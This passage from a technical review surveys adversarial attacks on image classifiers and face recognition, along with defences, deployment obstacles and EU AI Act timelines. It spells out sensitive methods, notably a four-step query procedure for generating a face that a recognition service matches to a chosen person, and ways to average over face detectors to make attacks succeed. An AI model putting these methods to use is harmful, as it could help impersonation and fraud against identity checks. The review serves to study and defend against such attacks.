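The large EfficientNet looks like the best defence if the attacker has to work from other models, but a very small amount of noise reduces its accuracy to zero when the attacker can use its weights. The noise-trained ResNet-152 seems almost unaffected by noise transferred from other models but loses nearly 29 points of accuracy to noise computed on it directly.

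The style attack, GA-DMI-FSA, transferred well to both noise-trained networks. When Fazlija and colleagues used the same attack, however, it fooled their noise-trained ResNet-50 only 3.6% of the time. The difference suggests that the attack's strength depends heavily on its settings and the choice of source models.

The same caution applies to several of the earlier results. cAdv's transferred pictures fooled a noise-trained ResNet152 about 10 to 19% of the time, but when Fazlija and colleagues ran cAdv directly against a noise-trained ResNet-50, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. A noise-trained ResNeXt mislabelled 60.1% of Natural Color Fool's transferred pictures, including its ordinary mistakes, while a direct attack on the ResNet-50 succeeded 92.2% of the time. Because the networks differ, these comparisons give only a rough idea of how much adapting an attack to the defence raises its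 success rate.

The hue-saturation shift did better when transferred than when used directly. Transferred pictures raised a noise-trained ResNet-152's error rate by about 26 points, while the direct attack on the ResNet-50 succeeded only 14.2% of the time. A random search gains less from access to the model, and the number of random draws may also have differed.

The JPEG, feature-squeezing and greyscale figures for cAdv and Natural Color Fool also come from attacks designed without taking the defence into account, so an attacker who did take it into account could do at least as much damage. By contrast, Shamsabadi and colleagues let ColorFool query the defended network, and Laidlaw and Feizi computed ReColorAdv anew for each trained model, so their results are better evidence about the defences they tested.

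### Training on noise, on colours and on perceived distance

In adversarial training, what a network learns to resist depends largely on the attack used to train it. Kang, Sun and colleagues argued in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) that attackers will not stick to small pixel changes. They built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, from attacks that a defence had not seen in training, including four new ones, and found that the defences of the time gave little protection against such attacks.

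Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover many attacks at once by training on any change that a person would hardly notice. They approximated what people notice with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a network responds to two pictures. If φ(x) is the list of the network's internal responses to picture x, scaled so that no layer dominates because of its size, the distance is

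d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Their method, perceptual adversarial training or PAT, chooses the classifier's weights θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max of loss( f(x′), y ) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

For each training picture x with label y, the inner part searches for the most damaging picture within distance ε, and the outer part adjusts the weights to classify that picture correctly. The inner search can combine noise, recolouring and small movements of pixels, as long as the total distance stays within ε. In one version of PAT, this distance is computed from the classifier's own internal responses, and in another from those of a separate network, AlexNet.

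To check whether LPIPS distance matches what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues showed crowd workers an original and an attacked picture for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers for seven attacks at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often the workers saw a difference.

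This result concerns whether people notice a difference between two pictures. In Wei and colleagues' study of faces, LPIPS failed to predict a different judgement, whether a single picture looks natural. LPIPS may therefore work well as a limit on subtle changes but poorly as a test of whether blond hair looks believable.

The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories. Laidlaw and colleagues ran the attacks against each trained network. "All five" is the share of pictures that the network classified correctly under each of five attacks: ReColorAdv, two kinds of noise, sideways movement of pixels, and changes to the picture's JPEG coding. LPA, their own attack, searches for an altered picture that the network misclassifies within a set LPIPS distance of the original.

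| Training | Untouched | ReColorAdv | L-infinity noise | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity noise | 81.7 | 37.5 | 55.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 noise | 75.3 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| ReColorAdv | 90.1 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAT, own responses | 72.6 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

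Training on ReColorAdv gave by far the best protection against ReColorAdv, and accuracy on untouched pictures rose by a point. But it gave almost no protection against noise, so an attacker could switch methods. PAT is the only training method in the table that resisted a wide range of attacks fairly well, and it did so without training on any of the five attacks. It lowered accuracy on untouched pictures by 13 to 17 points, and LPA still defeated it almost every time.

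On CIFAR-10, PAT kept 71.0% accuracy under ReColorAdv, compared with 65.0% for a network trained on ReColorAdv and 54.5% for one trained on noise. In Laidlaw and Feizi's earlier test, noise training had done slightly better than colour training. The reversal suggests that the earlier ranking depended on the network or training details.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained networks on whichever attack did the most damage to each picture. On CIFAR-10, the best of these networks classified 21.4% of pictures correctly under every attack. The AlexNet version of PAT managed 27.8% and took a quarter of the time to train.

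A more basic limitation of PAT is that Laidlaw and colleagues designed it for changes that people can't see, which they distinguish from unrestricted attacks. ReColorAdv fits this aim because its changes are small, but an attack that turns a beige wall purple does not. They didn't test PAT against the hue-saturation shift, cAdv or ColorFool. Raising the limit ε enough to include a purple wall would also allow many other large changes, some of which might alter what the picture shows.

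### What a certificate covers

The proof behind a certified defence such as randomised smoothing covers only changes with an L2 size below the certified radius. A large recolouring exceeds that radius, so the model may misclassify the recoloured image without contradicting the proof.

Recolouring only a few pixels can take a picture outside the covered region. If one pixel turns from red (200, 40, 40) to green (40, 200, 40), two of its values change by 160, so the L2 size of the change is √(160² + 160²), or about 226. The largest radius possible in Kakizaki and Yoshida's test was about 628, which would cover this change in only seven of a picture's 50,176 pixels.

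Transformation-specific smoothing measures the attack differently. It adds random noise to the setting of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation or the strength of a brightness change, instead of adding it to every pixel. The idea also works for the hue part of the hue-saturation shift. Let x^δ be the picture x with every hue moved by δ, as a fraction of the colour wheel. The classifier takes a vote over many random shifts:

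g(x) = the most common answer of f(x^ε), with ε drawn at random

If the attacker shifts the hue by δ first, the vote is over x^(δ+ε), because hue shifts simply add up. This is the same situation as in ordinary smoothing, except that the attacker now has one number to change instead of 150,528. If ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the winning class has a share p of the vote, the answer can't change as long as

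|δ| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ at 0.25 and p at 92%, the limit is 0.35, which covers a hue shift from red to green across the whole picture. If ε is instead spread evenly over the colour wheel, δ + ε is too, so a hue shift can't change the expected vote except through small rounding errors when the attacker saves the picture.

The guarantee covers only a hue shift shared by every pixel. Saturation shifts don't add up in the same way, because the attack clips saturation at 0 and 1. If a pixel with a saturation of 0.1 loses 0.3, it becomes grey, and adding 0.3 back makes it more vivid than before. The guarantee also doesn't apply to ReColorAdv, which can move different colours in different directions, or to cAdv, which can give two pixels of the same colour different new ones. The defence also has to classify many copies of each picture, and spreading their hue shifts evenly around the colour wheel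 means it can't use hue to tell a lemon from a lime.

### Removing or randomising colour

Turning pictures grey removes almost all of cAdv's effect but fails against ReColorAdv, which can also change lightness. It even made training on ReColorAdv less effective, so colour can evidently help a network resist the attack as well as mislead it. In Laidlaw and Feizi's test, CIFAR-10 networks trained on ReColorAdv had 38.9% accuracy under the attack when they worked on grey pictures and 45.8% when they worked in colour. The grey network was also about three points less accurate on untouched pictures.

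Training on randomly shifted colours keeps the colour information but makes the network rely on it less. Hosseini and Poovendran's network, trained this way, kept most of its accuracy even though the attacker could query it. But the training and the attack used the same kind of shift, and the test didn't include attacks that change different colours or regions in different ways.

A system could also apply a random colour shift to each picture it receives. An attacker who knows this can average the gradient over many shifts and look for a change that works for most of them, much as OPS does for other random transformations.

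### Cleaning pictures with a diffusion model

DiffPure adds noise to a picture, then fills in the fine detail with a diffusion model trained on natural pictures, which usually don't contain adversarial patterns. The classifier needs no retraining, but every picture has to go through a large generative model first.

A broad recolouring should survive this defence better than faint noise does. Suppose the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 40 on the 255-point scale. That easily hides a change of 8 in a single pixel, but over a patch of 50 by 50 pixels the noise largely cancels out, leaving the average colour accurate to within about 40/√2,500, or 0.8. If an attack has shifted the whole patch by 25, the model can still detect the new colour and should leave it in place if it looks plausible. More noise would hide the shift better but would also destroy more of the real picture.

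The benchmark results partly fit this. After DiffPure, the classifier mislabelled 8.7% of the pictures from the ten-step noise attack and 34.3% of those from DiffAttack, whose changes are broader. But it also mislabelled 88.9% of those from OPS, another noise attack, so cleaning doesn't reliably remove noise either. None of these attacks took DiffPure into account. An adaptive attacker would run each candidate picture through the cleaning step and the classifier, backpropagate through both, and average over several runs because the cleaning is random. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well DiffPure would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

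### Defences for faces

Most of the evidence on defences comes from object classifiers. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, tested PAT only on general objects. This evidence applies only partly to faces. Ignoring hue makes sense for cars, which come in many colours. It would help a face recogniser handle dyed hair, but would do little against SemanticAdv's changes to facial features or a diffusion attack that reshapes the jaw.

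Adversarial training on face edits has the best results so far. When Shapira and colleagues trained their recogniser on BoundStyle, it recovered about half of the correct matches it had lost to the attack. Qiu and colleagues had earlier trained on noise, which gave little protection against SemanticAdv. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but they fit the pattern among object classifiers, where training helps most against the kind of change it includes.

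Cleaning the images has worked less well as a defence. Flux-Guard still outperformed rival methods after DiffPure cleaned the images, even though it did not account for cleaning when computing its edits. An attacker who did account for it could probably do better.

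## What the attacks mean for face recognition in use

Most of the digital experiments on faces give the recogniser a cropped photograph and read off the score. A system in use adds several steps before and after that, and an edited image has to get through all of them:

1. **Capture.** A camera takes a picture, or the user uploads one. An edited file needs that upload or a way in behind the camera, while worn makeup has to survive the lighting and the compression.
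2. **Live-face check.** Software, sometimes with extra sensors, looks for signs of paper, a screen or a mask.
3. **Face detection.** A detector finds the face and crops the picture around it, which may cut off edited hair.
4. **Alignment and resizing.** The software turns and scales the crop to put the eyes in a standard position, then shrinks it, which removes fine detail.
5. **Embedding.** The edit has to move the embedding of a network that the attacker has probably never seen.
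6. **Threshold.** The score has to fall on the wrong side of a limit that the operator chooses and can change.
7. **Human review.** In some systems a person checks the result, often with both faces side by side.

Human review is a bigger obstacle for an impersonator than for a dodger. A reviewer may compare the two faces after a false match, but a camera system that finds no match normally raises no alert, so nobody checks the result.

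### Showing a face to the camera

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera an object or their own features in a way "intended to interfere with system policy". These include printed portraits, silicone masks, tattooed eye shadow and computed makeup. Computed makeup is a hard case for a live-face check because the face is live. A detector trained to find the edge of a tablet or the texture of silicone may miss it, and one that flagged heavy makeup would turn away many honest users.

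NIST tested 82 such detectors from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 ordinary pictures (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). For each type of attack, the table gives the percentage of attacks that the best detector missed when it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary still pictures. NIST tested detection of impersonation and evasion (dodging) separately.

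| Type of attack | Missed, impersonation | Missed, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Printed or displayed photograph | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| The same, with the edges out of view | 0.5 | 6 |
| Silicone mask | 0.0 | 5 |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2 | 14 |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13 | 62 |

Different algorithms did best on different types of attack, so no single product achieved all these figures. NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well. Makeup may be among the undisclosed types. Four good algorithms with their scores combined beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack.

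These were prototypes from early 2023 that worked only from recorded pictures and video. Ngan and colleagues didn't test depth sensors, infrared light or systems that ask the user to blink or turn their head. The US Department of Homeland Security later tested 21 systems on smartphones. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, one system that needed no action from the user missed no attacks and kept false alarms within the 3% limit on two Android phones, but not on an iPhone 14. The only other such system to catch every attack exceeded the limit on all three phones.

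### Feeding a file in behind the camera

BSI, the British standards body, describes an injection attack as one that bypasses the camera by modifying the data flow. A live-face check can look for signs of paper when someone holds up a printed SemanticAdv portrait, but those signs are absent when the same portrait is injected as a file. NIST's test did not cover injection, but Ngan and colleagues note that on personal devices it is hard to tell a real camera from a virtual one, which is software that imitates a camera.

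Chris Allgrove of Ingenium, a laboratory that tests biometric products, regards presentation attack detection as fairly mature and injection as the industry's main fear in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026). His laboratory has a commercial interest in that view, but the view fits the NIST results for photographs and masks. In Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), Allgrove lists three places where an attacker can inject a file: the camera feed, the app or device, and the connection between the app and the remote server.

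One defence described at the same event shows random shapes on the user's screen and checks for their reflections in the user's eyes. A portrait prepared in advance can't contain the right reflections, and Adv-TGD is too slow to add them in time. A trained generator like Kakizaki and Yoshida's is faster, but it would have to reproduce the reflections in every frame.

Standards for testing injection detection are recent. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), better known as CEN/TS 18099, is a European specification approved for provisional use, initially for three years. It leaves presentation attacks to ISO/IEC 30107, according to the scope in the Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). ISO's page for *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, which is still a working draft. Biometric Update's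 *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as its planned year of publication.

Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* reports that no attack succeeded in 900 attempts when the laboratory BixeLab tested Idemia Public Security's software against the European specification. The software wrongly rejected two of 300 legitimate transactions. Even if all 900 attempts were independent attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The ten attack types included deepfakes, face swaps, replays, morphs and animated avatars. The article doesn't name the other five, so it is unclear whether they included pictures optimised to fool a recogniser.

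Neither kind of test fits a service that only asks for a photograph, because the attacker sends an edited file through the normal channel without showing anything to a camera or tampering with the data flow.

### How cropping weakens an attack

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured how much face detection and resizing interfere with an attack. They gave the attacker the weights of the recogniser, an ArcFace model, and hid only how the picture was prepared. They applied three kinds of noise meant for dodging (LowKey, MIM and TIP-IM) to 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities, and tried seven face detectors and four ways of resizing.

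The table gives some of their success rates in percent, at a false accept rate of 5 in 100. In the fifth row, the attacker averaged over several detectors and resizing methods.

| Attacker's detector | System's detector | LowKey | MIM | TIP-IM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | MTCNN | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| MTCNN | RetinaFace | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| MTCNN | Dlib | 96 | 97 | 99 |
| MTCNN | OpenCV | 66 | 69 | 84 |
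| MTCNN, with averaging | OpenCV | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| Centerface | OpenCV | 22 | 31 | 51 |

Changing the detector weakened attacks by between almost nothing and 78 percentage points. Detectors draw the box around a face differently, so noise fitted to one crop reaches the network at a different position and scale in another. Croft and colleagues also found that the recogniser relied on different parts of the face when the crop changed. The overlap between two detectors' boxes explained only 15% of the variation in how much an attack weakened. TIP-IM held up best, probably because it already rotates and shifts the picture at random while computing the noise.

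Part of the difference comes from the thresholds. Pictures altered by LowKey had an average similarity to the originals of 0.56 with Dlib's crops and 0.39 with OpenCV's, yet the attack succeeded more often with Dlib. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, so Dlib's must have been higher. This would happen if the recogniser separates strangers less well on Dlib's crops, in which case it may also miss more genuine matches. The study doesn't report how often each set-up failed on untouched photographs.

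The resizing method barely mattered, except that MIM hardly changed the embedding when the attacker computed the attack through nearest-neighbour resizing. That method keeps only one pixel from each small block, so MIM probably altered only those few pixels.

To restore the success rate, the attacker averages the loss over nine versions of the picture at each step, five cropped by different detectors and four resized in different ways. This raised LowKey's success rate against OpenCV from 66% to 90%. But the detectors used for averaging came from the same software library as those in the test, so the attacker may have prepared for the detector the system used. Croft and colleagues did not report how averaging affects the worst pairings, such as Centerface with OpenCV.

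The noise also disturbs the face detector. The main tests reused the face box from the original photograph, whereas a real system would detect the face again in the altered one. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN on the altered photograph, the new box differed slightly from the old one, and the similarity between the LowKey picture and the original rose from −0.58 to −0.30. The attack became weaker even though the attacker and the system used the same detector.

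The study covers only noise. Smooth colour, such as blush or eye shadow, should depend less on the exact position of the crop, but nobody has measured this in the same way. Hair colour is vulnerable for a different reason, because a tight crop may remove most of the hair. Croft and colleagues used photographs that were already aligned, so the effect of alignment is also unknown. Glasses might disturb alignment, because Qiu and colleagues were able to use them to mislead a facial landmark detector.

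### Building a face from a service's scores

Qiu and colleagues attacked Face++ and AliYun with pictures made on other networks, hoping they would transfer. Kim and colleagues instead queried the service they were attacking. Their method generates a new face rather than editing a photograph. The service matches this face to a chosen person, although it may differ from that person in sex or ethnic group.

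The attack works because recognisers accept faces whose embeddings are quite far from the target's. Suppose an embedding has d numbers and the attacker uses only k directions, all of which produce female faces. For a target unrelated to those directions, the average squared cosine similarity to the closest combination of them is k/d. With 100 directions and 512 numbers, the similarity is about √(100/512), or 0.44. Many recognisers set their threshold for a match at 0.34 or lower, so for almost any man there should be a female face that passes as him.

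To find it without knowing the service's model, the attacker goes through four steps:

1. Compute the embeddings of many female faces with a public recogniser, find the 100 main directions in which they vary, and generate one face for each direction.
2. Ask the service how similar the target's photograph is to each of the 100 faces, and convert the answers into a list of cosine similarities, s.
3. Correct for the similarity of the 100 faces to one another by computing the weights w = R⁻¹s, where R contains the similarities between all pairs of them.
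4. Add up the public recogniser's embeddings of the 100 faces, weighted by w, and generate a face from the result.

With only two faces, which have a similarity of 0.2, a target that scores 0.5 and 0.3 against them gets weights of about 0.46 and 0.21. Without this correction for the similarity between faces, the success rate on one collection fell from 93.9% to 69.3%.

The attacker needs 100 comparisons for each target. The attacker also needs up to 10,000 comparisons to build the matrix R, but only once, since R doesn't depend on the target. All 100 faces are fixed in advance, so a service that watches for a series of slightly changed pictures would not find one.

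On Amazon's CompareFaces, 86 to 94% of the generated faces passed the default threshold of 0.8 on two collections of targets. At 0.99, the threshold Amazon suggests for law enforcement, 5 to 14% passed. On a third collection, CelebA-HQ, 92 to 99% passed at 0.8 and 9 to 41% at 0.99. With a different face generator on the first two collections, 67 to 84% passed at 0.8 and 0 to 3% at 0.99. Software judged whether each face had the intended sex or ethnic group. The main results include no test of whether people found the faces convincing.

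### A live person and a false picture

An edited photograph shows a real person whom friends or a clerk might recognise, and there is usually an original to compare it with. A generated face does not show a real person, and the attacker can choose its sex and produce any number of such faces. A reviewer looking for signs of retouching may find an ordinary portrait.

An attack can also get past the live-face check by altering the stored picture that the live face is compared with. Kim and colleagues used their own selfies as the targets and registered the generated faces as profile pictures on Tinder, Bumble and Badoo. They report that they then passed the apps' live video checks and received verification badges, even where the profile showed someone of a different sex. The live video was genuine and showed an undisguised person, so only the stored picture was false. A fraudster could use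 such a profile for a romance scam, with the badge making the victim more likely to trust it. Kim and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made, and they put off publishing the supporting material until a journal or conference accepted the paper.

This doesn't help someone break into another person's account, because the stored picture shows the victim. The attacker would still have to present or inject a face that matches it.

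A service could stop returning scores or add random errors to them, but the errors would also make the scores less useful to honest customers. Kim and colleagues trained a prototype recogniser with a stricter threshold built in, and the attack's success rate fell by more than 80%. Raising the threshold on an existing model instead would reject too many genuine users.

### Uploads, phones, gates and surveillance cameras

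Whether an edited face image is a serious threat or useless depends mainly on how pictures get into the face recognition system.

| Setting | Way in for an edited file | Main obstacle for a worn disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Remote check with an uploaded image | The ordinary upload | None, unless the service also takes live video |
| Phone unlocking | Tampering with the phone | Depth and infrared sensors, where the phone has them |
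| Border gate | The passport photograph, or tampering with the gate | Live-face check and nearby officers |
| Camera surveillance | Tampering with the video feed | Many frames from several angles |

Services that accept uploaded pictures come closest to the laboratory experiments, because the file goes straight to the face detector and the attacker can often try again with another picture. If a remote service requires live video, a single edited picture is not enough.

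A phone maker controls the hardware, so it can add the depth sensors and near-infrared light that NIST left out of its test. A near-infrared picture doesn't record visible colours, so a hair or lip colour chosen from red, green and blue values should lose most of its effect. Phones that unlock with an ordinary selfie camera lack this protection. In either case the attacker needs to have the phone.

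At a border gate, the traveller's live face has to match the photograph in the passport. Ngan and colleagues cite such gates as a case where operators must keep false alarms low, so the relevant error rates are those at a 1% limit. Some gates have no special sensors and send the picture to a server for checking. Someone with an edited file has a better chance with the passport application. If the authority accepted a photograph that matches two people, either of them could later walk through the gate undisguised, much as Kim and colleagues passed the video check. The passport office would have to miss the edit, and the picture would have to match both people at the gate's threshold. The diffusion attacks' success rates are a poor guide to whether it would match, because all were measured at a loose threshold.

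An attacker has little opportunity to edit a surveillance camera's images, but can wear makeup in front of it. The people filmed haven't agreed to a check, so the system can't prompt them to turn their heads and has only the pictures to use. In NIST's test, results were worse for evasion than for impersonation. The corridor experiment by Guetta and colleagues is the most relevant evidence for surveillance, but a wanted person would have to stay unrecognised over many days and cameras.

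### Reported fraud

Biometric Update's coverage mentions a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong that cost a company about $25 million, but the false faces on the video call deceived an employee, not a face recognition system. Allgrove describes online communities that share injection methods for attacking the systems themselves, including one with 45,000 users, and says that most attacks are on Android devices.

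The scale of injection attacks is uncertain. Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* cites a market report's forecast of more than 300 million attacks in 2028. *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, also from Biometric Update, attributes a forecast of more than 4 billion by 2028 to the same report, which its publishers sell to the industry. The figures may count different things, but neither article explains the gap.

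These accounts describe replays, deepfakes and face swaps. None describes a fraud that used an optimised recolouring or computed makeup, and the closest example is Kim and colleagues' own test on the dating apps. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such fraud has happened, because a successful impersonation would look like an ordinary match in the operator's records and a successful dodger would leave no alert. But criminals may also have little use for these methods, since a good face swap works without any knowledge of the recogniser.

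### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. It names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them where appropriate. The article sets no limit on the size of the change to an input, so it covers recolouring and makeup as well as noise. It also sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

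Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, determines which systems the duty covers. The list includes remote biometric identification, such as searching for people in camera footage where the law allows it, but excludes systems whose only purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be. The biometrics entry therefore doesn't cover phone unlocking, most remote identity checks, or gates that only compare a traveller with a passport. The duty applies mainly where an attacker would want to avoid being recognised, while most of the face attacks in the research aim at impersonation.

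The duty in Article 15 is not yet in force. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The rules will now apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these systems include biometrics, and gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, so they cover Article 15, which is in Section 2.

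Other rules also apply to remote identity checks. The vendor Veridas told Biometric Update that ETSI TS 119 461, a European technical standard for identity proofing, requires testing under CEN/TS 18099, and that financial institutions must comply with new anti-money-laundering rules from 10 July 2027. Veridas sells a certified product, so it has an interest in describing the requirement as strict.
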